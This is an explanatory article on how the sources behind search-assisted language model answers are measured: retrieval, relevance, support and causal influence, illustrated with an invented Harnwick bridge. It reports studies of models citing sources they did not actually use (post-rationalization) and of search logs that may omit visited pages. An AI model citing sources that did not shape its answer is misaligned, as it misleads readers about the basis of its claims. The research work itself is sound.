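# Search run, source relevant, claim supported, answer influenced: four claims about the sources behind a language model's answer, and how each is measured

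## What are the four different things one can say about a source behind an answer?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using patterns stored in its numerical weights during training. Its parametric knowledge is what it can state from those weights alone. That knowledge has gaps and a cut-off date, so developers often connect the model to a search engine or a document store. The system retrieves sources, which may be web pages, documents or passages from them. The model reads some of their text, and the answer includes citations, which are markers that link parts of the answer to particular sources. Researchers call this general design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

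If an answer links to a town's history page, one can make four separate claims about that source: the system searched and found the page, the page is about the matter in question, it says what the answer says, and the model got the answer from it. Readers tend to assume all four when they see a citation, but no single kind of evidence settles them all.

### How a system produces a search-assisted answer

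In the search feature that Google offers developers for Gemini, the model first reads the prompt and determines whether a search could improve the answer. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, which documents the equivalent feature for Claude, lists recent news and current prices among the things that lead Claude to search, and established facts among the things it answers without searching.

If the model decides to search, it writes one or more queries and the system runs them. Claude typically runs one to three searches for a question about a single fact, but can run ten or more to compare several companies or products. Some text from the results then enters the context, which is all the text available to the model when it writes, including the question. The basic version of Anthropic's tool puts every result in the context. In newer versions, Claude can first write and run code that filters the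 results, so a page can appear in a search without reaching the context. The search trace is the record of a run's queries, results, page visits and citations.

The model then writes the answer, and the system adds citations either during the writing or afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that finish the answer first and then look for documents that match it. A citation from such a system cannot reflect how the answer was produced, because the answer already existed. In other systems, the model writes the citations along with the text. The distinction is not always clear. Cohere's Command R+, the model that Wallat and colleagues tested, predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them.

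We can estimate how common each arrangement is only from the research literature. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers and counted 126 approaches that bring in outside evidence. In 58% of these, the system retrieves before writing, in 18% after writing, and in 4% while writing. In the remaining 20%, the user supplies the documents and there is no search.

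### One question and three sources

Suppose someone asks in what year the bridge in Harnwick, an invented town, opened. The model searches, and three sources come back and enter the context:

- Source A, the town's history page: "Harnwick Bridge opened to traffic in May 1932."
- Source B, a newspaper report on repairs: "Builders laid the first stone of Harnwick Bridge in 1929."
- Source C, the website of a card club: "Harnwick Bridge Club has met every Thursday since 1951."

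The model answers that Harnwick Bridge opened in 1932 and cites source A. The answer contains one claim, a statement that a reader can check. Here are the four things one might say about source A.

| Statement about source A | Question it answers | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A search returned it | Did the system run a search, and did A come back? | The search trace |
| It is relevant | Does A bear on when the bridge opened, whatever the answer says? | A relevance judgment, which compares the source with the question |
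| It supports the claim | Could a reader conclude from A that the bridge opened in 1932? | A support judgment, which compares the source with the claim |
| It influenced the answer | Would the output differ if A were absent, or if A had different content? | An intervention: someone removes or changes A and runs the model again |

Relevance and support are easy to confuse. Source B is relevant because it concerns the building of the right bridge, but it doesn't show that the bridge opened in 1932. Support is also distinct from truth. If source A, the history page, had the year wrong and the model copied it, the source would support a false claim and the citation would still be correct.

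Influence comes in degrees. Suppose a model would write 1932 with probability 0.95 when source A is present and 0.60 when it is missing. The most likely answer is 1932 either way, but source A raises its probability by 35 percentage points. A test that removes the source and compares only the final text would miss this influence.

### Why the four do not form a ladder

A source that influenced the answer need not have supported it, been relevant, or come from a search, so the claims in the table are not cumulative.

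A source can support a claim without having influenced the answer. The history of Harnwick may have appeared often enough in the training data that the model would have written 1932 without any sources in its context. In that case, it produces the year from its weights and then cites source A because A gives the same year. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany gives the same answer with the same citation whether it takes "Berlin" from a document or produces it from its weights and then finds a document that matches.

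Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tried to count such cases. They took answers containing a value, usually a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They then replaced that value with a false one in every passage and asked the question again. If a model repeated the original value, they concluded that it had answered from memory. Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims for which the test gave a clear result. The four largest models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims where they repeated the original value, about as often as to claims they took from the passages.

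These rates may be too high. A model might rely on a passage that looks sound and fall back on memory only when an edit makes the passage look wrong, and the test would then count a source as unused even though the model had used it. The results are consistent with this. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that these models sometimes give answers that a source supports but did not influence, and weaker evidence about how often they do so.

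A source can influence an answer without supporting it if the model misreads the source. For example, the model reads in source B that builders laid the first stone in 1929, mistakes this for the opening date, and answers 1929. The error disappears when source B is removed, so B caused the answer, though it does not give 1929 as the opening date. Cases like this are part of why Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) built *ContextCite*, a method for tracing a model's statement back to the parts of the context that led to it. A check for supporting text may find nothing behind a misread fact, but a search for causes should find the sentence the model misread, which is what someone correcting the answer needs.

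A source can also have influence without being relevant. Source C is in the context only because a search engine matched the words "Harnwick" and "Bridge", but a model might mistakenly take 1951 from it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) documented a subtler effect in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They asked a 7-billion-parameter model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then copied four words of that answer onto the end of another passage in the context, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

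That could be an isolated case, but Khan and Bhuyan also ran the test systematically. They replaced one passage in the context with a passage retrieved for a different question and added four words from the model's earlier answer. Depending on the dataset, the added words accounted for a citation of the irrelevant passage in 2.1% to 10.8% of the same model's claims. Without the added words, the models in the study (this one and three search agents that other groups had trained from it) cited an irrelevant passage in only 17 of 7,625 records. The irrelevant passage changed the citation here, even though the passage that supported the claim was still in the context. In the Joker case, checking only the actor's name would have shown no influence, so a statement about influence has to specify which part of the output it concerns.

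Finally, an answer can cite a source when no search appears in the record. The user may have pasted the history page into the conversation, or the model may have no search tool and write the reference from memory, which Schreieder and colleagues class as "pure LLM" (large language model) attribution. Wallat and colleagues recall that early versions of ChatGPT often did this badly, with broken links and invented titles. A search may also have run but been left out of the record. For example, Anthropic's tool has a setting that drops search queries and results from the response once a completed piece of code has used them.

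### The one firm dependency

A source can affect the answer through the context only if some of its text reached the context. If filtering code discards source A before the model sees any of it, the model did not read 1932 there, even if the answer cites it. If code extracts the date from the history page and passes only "1932" to the model, some of the page's text has still reached the context.

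Text must reach the context to influence the answer through it, but text that reaches the context may have no effect, as with the model that already knew the year. The rule covers only influence through the context because a source can also affect the answer through the model's weights. The history page may have been in the training data, in which case it could have helped cause the answer that way, and removing it from the context would not reveal this.

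### What "faithfulness" and "attribution" mean in different papers

The literature on citations has no agreed names for these distinctions, and "faithfulness" is the term used least consistently. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions: the system retrieved the document as context, the document supports the statement (support), and it had a causal effect on the statement (influence). A citation can therefore be unfaithful because the source had no influence, as with source A if the model already knew the year, or because the source doesn't support the statement, as with source B if the model misread the newspaper report.

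They proposed the definition because some earlier papers had used the word for the agreement between a document and a statement, and others for a document's effect on the model. Papers still use it in both senses. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) uses "citation faithfulness" for whether the cited source supports the claim. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) speaks of a "faithfulness gap" when an answer is correct but its citations do not support its claims. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a citation is faithful if the cited document causally influenced the statement. Readers therefore need to know how a "faithfulness score" was obtained before they can interpret it. A score obtained only by comparing texts measures support.

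Other terms are also used inconsistently, though they cause less confusion. "Citation correctness" and "groundedness" usually mean support. But Google calls its whole search feature "grounding", and in its documentation it identifies a successfully grounded response by its citations and describes no test of support or influence. Schreieder and colleagues found that 75% of the papers in their survey use the term citing evidence, 62% attributing and 13% quoting. Some papers use several of these terms for similar work.

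"Attribution" is ambiguous in the same way as "faithfulness", but clearer terms exist for its two meanings. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes two research communities that were using the word for unrelated techniques. People who worked on citations meant finding a source that supports an output, which the paper calls corroborative attribution. People who worked on training data meant finding the training examples that led the model to produce the output, which the paper calls contributive attribution.

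The corroborative test scores a source 1 if it corroborates the relevant piece of the output and 0 otherwise. "Corroborates" can mean that the source contains the same words, contains a valid paraphrase, or logically implies the statement. The contributive test scores a source between 0 and 1 for how important it was to a particular model, based on what the model would have done if its developers had trained it without that source. One version checks whether the meaning of the output changes. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If a model trained without some document gives "at least 3,000 kilometres" instead, the document contributed. If it gives 3,475,000 metres, the document did not contribute, because the meaning is the same.

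Contributive attribution first concerned training data, and Worledge and colleagues restricted their definition to it. In an appendix, they suggested a different counterfactual for documents in the context, asking what the model would output without the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the contributive idea to the context and measured it by deleting parts of the context and recording how the probability of the original response changed. This is much easier than training a new model without the Harnwick history page, because one only has to remove the page from the context and run the existing model again.

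Support is a relation between a source and a claim, so it doesn't depend on which model makes the claim. If a second model also answers that the bridge opened in 1932, source A supports that answer just as it supported the first model's. Influence has to be measured again for the second model, because that model may not have seen anything about Harnwick in training and may have gotten the year entirely from source A.

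## How can one tell that a search was run, and what do the logs leave out?

The first of the four claims, that a search returned the source, seems the easiest to check, because a system can keep a record of its own searches. But people use "it searched" for at least seven different events, and most records cover only some of them. For the question about Harnwick Bridge, the events are:

1. Search offered: the developer's program sends the question together with a search tool that the model may use.
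2. Search called: the model asks to use the tool.
3. Query sent: the search engine receives particular words, such as "Harnwick Bridge opening year".
4. Results returned: the engine sends back the addresses and titles of sources A, B and C, usually with short extracts called snippets.
5. Page opened: the system fetches the full history page.
6. Text placed in the context: the snippet, or some of the page's text, becomes part of what the model reads.
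7. Source cited: the answer links to source A.

OpenAI makes search optional by default, so a model that has the tool may answer without it, and developers who need a search have to require one. When a search fails with Anthropic's tool, the API still returns a success code for the request and puts the error inside the response. A search that matches nothing returns an empty list. A count of search calls will therefore include some that returned no sources. Even a successful search may not reach the live web, since OpenAI lets developers restrict the tool to cached and indexed pages.

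Models also often skip the fifth event. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave several models the same search results and recorded whether they opened any pages. Depending on the model, they answered between 2.6% and 76.0% of the test episodes without opening one, so they had seen snippets at most. Across the seven configurations, 6.4% of the snippet-only answers were out of date (87 of 1,366), compared with 1.3% of the answers that cited an opened page (8 of 632). This doesn't prove that opening pages prevents out-of-date answers, because the models chose when to open a page and the questions in the two groups may differ. It still suggests that a record of searches should distinguish pages returned as results from pages the system opened.

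### What the providers' records contain

Developers reach these models through an API (application programming interface), which returns the answer and a partial record of the search. The developer's request shows whether the model had a search tool. The table covers the other six events, based on the current guides from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

| Event | GPT models | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
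| Search called | `web_search_call` | `google_search_call` | `server_tool_use`, plus a count of searches |
| Query sent | Usually included, but not always | `queries` | `query` |
| Results returned | Addresses, if the developer asks for `sources` | No list of results | `url`, `title` and `page_age` for each result |
| Page opened | `open_page` and `find_in_page`, for reasoning models | No field described | Not part of the search tool; a separate tool fetches pages |
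| Text placed in the context | No field described | No field described | `encrypted_content`, which developers cannot read |
| Source cited | Address, title and position in the answer | Address, title and position in the answer | Address, title and up to 150 characters of the source |

Google's record is the least detailed. In the documented response, its `google_search_result` field holds only HTML for displaying search suggestions, not a list of results. In the Harnwick run, a developer would see the query and the citation of source A, but not the repair report or the card club's page. If the model had taken 1951 from the card club's page and cited the history page for it, the developer could not tell from this record that the search had returned the card club's page.

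Another, more structured Google format is Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata*, which lists sources, called grounding chunks, and links between those sources and parts of the answer. Google Cloud describes the object as containing the retrieved sources, but defines a chunk as evidence that supports a claim by the model. These are different things, because the search returned source B, which supports no claim in the answer. The format also has a field for a score between 0 and 1 that expresses confidence that a source supports a claim, but this field is empty for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

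OpenAI describes its optional `sources` list as the complete list of URLs that the model "consulted", and notes that it is often longer than the list of citations. "Consulted" could mean that the model read a page, a snippet or just a title. Developers can set the amount of search text in the context to low, medium or high, but these settings do not correspond to a fixed number of tokens or sources, so developers cannot tell how much of each page the model received.

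Anthropic's record is the most complete, because it lists every result and includes the text in encrypted form. A developer has to send the encrypted text back to continue the conversation, but can read only the quotation attached to each citation. The quotation is limited to 150 characters, which is more than enough for Source A's sentence about May 1932. The list can include results that never reached the context, because Claude may have filtered them out with code first.

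None of the three is documented as providing a readable copy of what the model read, so outside researchers usually have to fetch the pages again. *Verified Misguidance* collected 396,670 distinct URLs cited by ten models and retrieved only 58.3% of them while respecting the sites' rules for automated visitors. Retrieved pages may also have changed since the model read them.

The fields can also contain mistakes. In late 2025, users on OpenAI's developer forum reported a wrong query recorded after several searches, a list of sources with no query, and missing citations. The reports are unconfirmed, and OpenAI may have fixed the problems since, but they are a reason to test a log before using it in a study.

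People who use a chat product instead of the API have less evidence of whether a search was run. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) got around this by recording the stream of events that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser. The crudest method is to check whether the answer has citations, and it works moderately well. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) had a collection of ChatGPT answers without search logs, so it sent the same 651 questions to a small OpenAI model through the API and noted when that model searched. Of the collected answers, 83.1% had no citation on questions where the API model did not search, compared with 7.1% where it did. Some of the mismatches are probably not errors of the method, because the runs were separate and a model may search for a question one day and not the next.

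### The gap between pages visited and pages cited

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses search logs to estimate how much web content models read without crediting it. The sample is 13,929 answers from March and April 2025, taken from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same question. The answers come from eleven search-enabled variants: four of OpenAI's GPT-4o, two of Google's Gemini and five of Perplexity's Sonar.

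Each answer's attribution gap is the number of distinct pages in the search log minus the number of distinct pages cited in the text. The calculation excludes citations that had no match in the log. Of all the answers, 15.6% had no recorded page visit and 30% had no citations, but these rates differed a lot among the three families.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
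| No page visit in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| No citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The families received different mixes of questions and logged different numbers of pages, so Strauss and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in two parts, known as a hurdle model. The first part estimates the probability that an answer has any gap, and the second estimates the size of the gap when there is one:

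expected gap = P(gap > 0) × E(gap | gap > 0)

They then calculated the result for a typical question about current affairs, with five pages in the log and an answer of 2,089 characters. The probability of a gap was 0.703 for Gemini, 0.993 for Sonar and 0.105 for GPT-4o, and the expected gaps were 3.04, 3.12 and 0.18 pages respectively. Gemini's figures imply about 4.3 uncited pages in the answers that had any. Sonar's expected gap is smaller than its median gap of 5 because the calculation assumes five logged pages, and Sonar usually logged about ten.

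Two models answered every question, and a further analysis used this pairing to estimate how many more citations a variant gives for each additional page in its log, adjusting for topic, answer length and the opposing model. The estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.45, so ten more logged pages went with about two more citations for the lowest variant and between four and five for the highest, both from the Sonar family. Strauss and colleagues infer that the gap depends on how a company builds its search system and not on a technical limit. That seems right as far as it goes, since two products from one company can differ so much.

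### Did the models read the pages in their logs?

Strauss and colleagues treat every page in a log as relevant and "consumed", assuming that the provider has already filtered out irrelevant visits. They say they use "consume", "read" and "search" interchangeably, but a log can't show that a page was relevant or that the model read it. In the Harnwick run, the search returned three pages and the answer cites one, so the gap is two. One of the two uncited pages belongs to a card club. The measure would count the club as an uncredited contributor to an answer about when a bridge opened, even if the model had ignored its page.

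Companies can also score better on this measure by keeping less complete logs. Suppose two systems each read ten pages and cite two. The one that logs all ten has a gap of eight, while the one that logs only the two it cites has a gap of zero.

Strauss and colleagues think something like this explains GPT-4o's near-zero gap. In some limited tests, OpenAI's chat interface showed far more visits than the API logs did. They also point out that 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages absent from its log. These missing pages suggest that the log was incomplete, but a log trimmed to exactly the cited pages would contain all of them. The trimming might have been careless or, as the paper allows, the model might have written some addresses from memory. So GPT-4o's figures cannot be compared with Sonar's, and the true size of GPT-4o's gap is unknown.

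Gemini's 92% needs a different caution, because it may partly reflect how the site displayed the responses. Strauss and colleagues counted citations that appeared in the text of the answer, as addresses or numbers. In the metadata format that Google has documented, the links between sources and passages come in a separate part of the response, and the developer's program has to insert them into the text. If the LMArena data came in this format, Google's system may have linked the answer to some of the pages that the study counted as visited but uncited, although people reading the answer would still have seen no citation.

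An answer without a search isn't necessarily a fault. The sample included questions about games and creative writing, and a request for a poem may need no sources.

### Newer counts

The variants in the study are well out of date. OpenAI currently recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for new search applications, and Google's list of supported models begins with Gemini 4 Argon. Newer studies use different questions and count slightly different things, so they can't show a precise trend, but answers without citations appear to be less common. *Verified Misguidance* found no citations in 7.2% of 112,000 responses from ten models. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found an average of 14.7 distinct sources per response for ChatGPT, 8.4 for Microsoft's Copilot, 7.9 for Perplexity and 7.3 for Gemini, whose median in the 2025 data was zero.

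Most search results go uncited. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared cited pages with result lists on four chat platforms. ChatGPT cited 13.3% of about 1.2 million result addresses, Claude 19.9%, DeepSeek 34.1% and Grok 1.8%. These rates depend heavily on how researchers collect the data. When the same study tested one model, Grok 4.3, the rate was 25.5%, about fourteen times the Grok platform's.

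Some citations are also still missing from the log. In the same data, 8,930 of ChatGPT's 168,510 cited addresses, or 5.3%, were not among its search results. The share was 4.6% for Claude and zero for DeepSeek. By contrast, *What Drives AI Citations?* found all 22,315 addresses cited by its small OpenAI model in the source lists that the API returned, and concluded that a page is cited only after the system has retrieved it. That conclusion is reasonable for this one model, but the match doesn't show that the list is complete, because the same match would occur if OpenAI's software added every cited page to the list.

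### What an open standard would record

Strauss and colleagues recommend that providers adopt a common format for search logs, and they point to OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines standard ways for software to record its operations. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out what such records should contain for language models. A span is the record of one operation, and three kinds matter here:

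- A retrieval span can hold the query and the documents that came back, each with an identifier and a relevance score.
- A tool span can hold the name of the tool, the input it received and the result it returned.
- A model span can hold all the messages that the model received, in order, and the messages it wrote.

An identifier and a relevance score for each document would show only what the search returned. Strauss and colleagues argue that these two fields would let anyone list every page the model saw, but the list would still include the card club's page if a filter had removed it before the model read anything. The messages in the model span are more useful because they would contain the actual sentences from sources A and B and show whether anything from source C was there.

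These are also the fields a developer is least likely to have. OpenTelemetry makes the query, the documents, the tool results and the messages optional. It advises against recording the messages by default, because they are often large and may contain private information, and it allows software to shorten them. The conventions, now in a separate repository, have the status "Development" and may still change. When the search runs on the provider's servers, the developer's software can record only the fields the provider sends back, which are those in the table above, so a standard format helps only if providers also supply the missing information.

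### What a complete and honest log would prove

Suppose a provider did so, and its log for the Harnwick question contained the query, all the results, every page opened, the full context and the answer. We could tell whether the search returned source A, whether the system opened the page or used only a snippet, and whether the sentence about May 1932 was in the context before the model wrote its answer. We could also spot citations to pages the model never received. If the context contained no text from the card club's page, we could rule out that page as an influence through the context.

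Someone would still have to read the sources to judge whether they were relevant and supported the claim, though the log would provide the right text to read. The log would not show whether the sources influenced the answer, because a model able to give the year without searching could produce the same log as one that took the year from source A.

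## How is a retrieved source judged relevant?

Information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, has worked for decades on how to judge whether a source bears on a question. Its researchers use "relevant" for three different properties of a source:

- The source is on the topic. Source B, the newspaper report on repairs, is about the right bridge.
- The source contains the answer. Source A says when the bridge opened, and source B doesn't.
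- The source helps a reader answer. Source A helps a model that would otherwise guess 1930, but does nothing for a model that already knows the year.

Programs often test the second property by searching the source for the reference answer as a string of characters. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) does this for one of its measures. The test is crude because if the reference answer is "1932", a page saying that Harnwick's cinema opened in 1932 would pass even if the question was about something else.

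### How people grade documents

The standard for human judgments is the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organizes every year. Research groups run their search systems on the same questions, and trained assessors grade what comes back. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, describe the scale for TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation:

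| Grade | Meaning | Example for the Harnwick question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing to do with the question | The card club's website |
| 1 | Related, but contains no part of an answer | The report on repairs |
| 2 | Contains at least part of an answer, but unclear or buried in other material | A long tourist guide that gives the opening year among hotel listings |
| 3 | Dedicated to the question and contains at least part of an answer | The town's history page |

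The scale combines the first two notions of relevance, since a source needs only to be on the right topic for grade 1 and must contain some of the answer for grade 2. It does not use the third notion.

The 2025 track used longer requests with several parts and a different grading scale, so a grade of 2 doesn't mean the same thing in both years. In Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, a passage gets grade 2 if it covers one part of the request, 3 if it covers two or three, and 4 if it covers four or more.

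The 2024 collection has about 113.5 million passages, far too many to grade, so TREC uses pooling. For each question, the organizers merged the top 20 passages from each of 77 submitted runs (a run is one system's ranked results for all the questions) and gave the assessors only this pool. For the 27 questions that assessors graded entirely by hand, the pool averaged 332 passages per question. On average, the assessors put 172 of these at grade 0 and 84 in the top two grades.

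Passages outside the pool have no grade, and the usual scoring programs treat them as irrelevant. This underrates a later system that finds good passages all the earlier systems missed. One safeguard is to report how much of each system's output has a grade. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), which covers a related TREC evaluation, reports this for the top 20 results and lists 17 runs with 94.3% to 98.8% graded. At those levels the missing grades can't matter much, but a new search product tested on an old collection could have far fewer of its results graded.

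### Precision, recall and nDCG

Suppose a search returns the history page, the card club's site and the tourist guide, in that order. Their grades are 3, 0 and 2. If grades 2 and above count as relevant, two of the three results are relevant:

precision at 3 = relevant results in the top 3 / 3 = 2/3

Recall is the fraction of all relevant documents that appear in the results. If the assessors found four relevant documents and two of them are in the top three results, recall at 3 is 2/4. On the web nobody knows the true total, so researchers use the number of relevant documents in the pool.

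Neither score takes account of order or of the difference between a 2 and a 3. Normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, uses both. It starts by dividing each grade by a discount that grows with rank, and adding up the results:

DCG = Σ gradeᵢ / log₂(i + 1), where i is the rank

For the three results this gives 3/1 + 0/1.585 + 2/2 = 4.0. The best possible order is 3, 2, 0, which gives 3/1 + 2/1.585 + 0/2 ≈ 4.26. The nDCG is the actual value divided by the ideal one, 4.0/4.26 ≈ 0.94. It falls 0.06 short of a perfect 1 because the system placed the card club above the tourist guide.

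This example uses the grade itself as the gain. Some programs use 2^grade − 1, which gives top grades more weight and produces a score of about 0.96 for the same list, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. The ideal order also normally includes graded documents that the system failed to return. If the pool held another grade-3 page, the ideal order would be 3, 3, 2, the ideal DCG would rise to about 5.89, and the score would fall to 0.68.

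### What a document adds for a reader model

nDCG rewards a system for putting high grades near the top, which is sensible for a person working down a list. Tian et al. (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call such scores insufficient as a proxy for how useful the results are to a model. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) found a small positive correlation between nDCG and the benefit to the model's answers. The correlation weakened as the context grew to include more documents, even though the average benefit kept rising.

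Reader utility measures the benefit directly. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues give a reader model one document and the question, score its answer, and subtract the score of the answer it gives with no document:

utility = F1(answer with the document) − F1(answer with no document)

F1 measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in a reference answer. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that are in the reference and the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer. Suppose the reference is "May 1932". With no document, the model answers "1932", so the shares are 1 and 1/2 and F1 is 0.67. With source A, it answers "May 1932" and F1 is 1. The utility of source A is the difference, 0.33.

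Without the subtraction, source A would score 1, mostly for information the reader could already give from memory. It would also score 1 with a reader that could give the full date from memory, even though the source had added nothing.

A negative utility can mean that a document misled the reader, but it doesn't always. In this experiment, a reader given a document must answer from it alone, or reply "UNANSWERABLE" if it can't. A reader that can give the date from memory would score 1 with no document. Given the card club's page, it would reply "UNANSWERABLE" as instructed and score 0, so the page's utility would be −1 even though it didn't mislead the reader.

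A document's utility also depends on which model reads it, and on that model reading it without other documents. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that when a search agent reads many documents over several steps, a document's utility gives almost no information about its influence on the run.

### Language models as judges of relevance

Assessors are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use language models to grade relevance. In the 2024 track, Upadhyay and colleagues compared the assessors' grades with those from UMBRELA, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to assign grades from 0 to 3. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of search systems that the two sets of grades put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

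For nDCG over the top 20 results, tau was 0.890 when each system's score was averaged over the 27 questions, so the judges disagreed about which system was better in roughly one pair out of 18. When systems were compared one question at a time, the average tau was only 0.553, so the judges disagreed on more than a fifth of the pairs. Averaging evidently cancels out many of the individual errors.

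UMBRELA was also more lenient than the assessors. It gave a 3 to 384 passages that they graded 2, and only 263 passages got a 3 from both. For a question about what Marius changed in the Roman empire, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a list of clues that described Marius without naming him, while the assessor gave it a 0. But the assessors weren't always right. One gave the top grade to a passage about cancer among people of Eastern European Jewish heritage when the question was about cancer rates on the east coast, presumably of the United States.

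Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the tool could replace manual grading for ranking systems. Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagree in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. Weak systems are easy to tell apart, which raises the overall tau, and among the 20 best systems tau was only 0.51. This is weaker evidence against the tool than it looks, because two people might also disagree about systems with such similar scores, and the 2024 study did not compare human assessors with each other.

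Clarke and Dietz's stronger objection is that a model judge does the same job as a search ranker, so developers can build the judge into the system it is supposed to test. One run in the track did nearly this, using GPT-4o to grade and compare passages before submitting them. It ranked 5th on UMBRELA's grades and 28th on the human assessors' grades. Clarke and Dietz then re-sorted every system's results by UMBRELA's grades. Scores based on the human grades also improved, so UMBRELA is a good ranker. But twelve systems now had an nDCG above 0.95 on UMBRELA's grades and only 0.68 to 0.72 on the human grades. Grading a search product's sources with a model similar to the one that ranked them risks the same inflation.

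The 2025 track found much the same pattern with newer models. A group of them that included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked whole systems much as the assessors did, but agreed with the assessors less on single requests. In a separate task on grading individual documents, Upadhyay and colleagues report that the best automated entry reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

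People also disagree with one another about relevance. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of a Brazilian Portuguese collection, four human annotators had kappas of 0.55 to 0.73 with one another. Most pairings of a model with a person fell between 0.41 and 0.60, and a few were lower. These figures can't be compared with TREC's 0.21 because the study used a version of kappa that penalizes near misses less. The models again tended to give higher grades. They agreed with one another more closely, at 0.63 to 0.91, but the highest figure came from one model answering two versions of the prompt. Agreement among model judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

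*Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier work in which model judges reproduced the human ranking of systems when the systems were scored by nDCG, but not by precision or recall for the top ten results. A model judge is thus reasonable for comparing many systems over many questions, but much weaker for deciding whether a particular page behind a particular answer was relevant.

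### Why a relevance grade settles neither support nor influence

Assessors grade a document's relevance by comparing it with the question, so the grade doesn't depend on the answer. In the 2025 track, for example, one request concerned the effects of sport on society, and a passage on college scholarships, racial integration and the sports business got the top grade of 4. When checked against three sentences from answers, the same passage fully supported a general one about pay, inclusion and business, partly supported one about Jackie Robinson and continuing racial inequality, and did not support one about COVID-19.

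The grade doesn't show whether a model used the passage, either. Even a passage with a low grade, such as the card club's page, may change the answer.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, tested this. They collected passages that didn't contain the answer to a question, some from a search engine and some written by a language model, and used an automatic check to discard any that stated or implied it. They then showed a model one passage at a time and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage had no answer. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

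distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

Passages above 0.8 counted as hard and those below 0.2 as weak. In the main test, the model received a passage that did contain the answer, either alone or with one distracting passage. The test used both orders and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the answer passage alone, and the percentage points that each model lost when a distractor was added:

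| Model | Correct with the answer passage alone | Points lost with a weak distractor | Points lost with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |

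A hard distractor lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 percentage points, even though the answer was still in the context. Extra text alone doesn't explain the drop, because a weak distractor also adds text and lowered accuracy much less. In one case, the question was which film has the song "On the Road Again". The hard distractor said that many people wrongly name *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and Falcon-3-3B gave that film as its answer, despite having a passage that pointed to the right one, *Honeysuckle Rose*.

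The drops overstate the effect of an average on-topic passage, since the hard passages were chosen because they had misled a model. The models are also small or old by current standards. Among the model-written passages, those that only covered a related topic distracted least, and those that tentatively offered a wrong answer distracted most. By that pattern, a report that tentatively dated the opening of Harnwick Bridge to 1929 would distract a model more than one that only described the bridge's repairs.

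Better search can still return distracting passages. Irrelevant passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those further down, and a second ranking step made the irrelevant passages in the top five even more distracting. Returning such passages can even raise a system's nDCG score, because a grade-1 passage adds to the score although it contains no part of the answer.

How much a passage affects the answer also depends on the model and its training. The film passage had a distracting effect of 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B, though the models broadly agreed on which passages were most distracting. On questions where none of the supplied passages was relevant, Llama-3.1-8B answered 12.8% correctly before Amiraz and colleagues trained it on examples with hard distractors, and 32.0% afterward. The test passages were the same both times, so no one could have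 predicted the change from their relevance grades.

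## How is a claim checked against its source?

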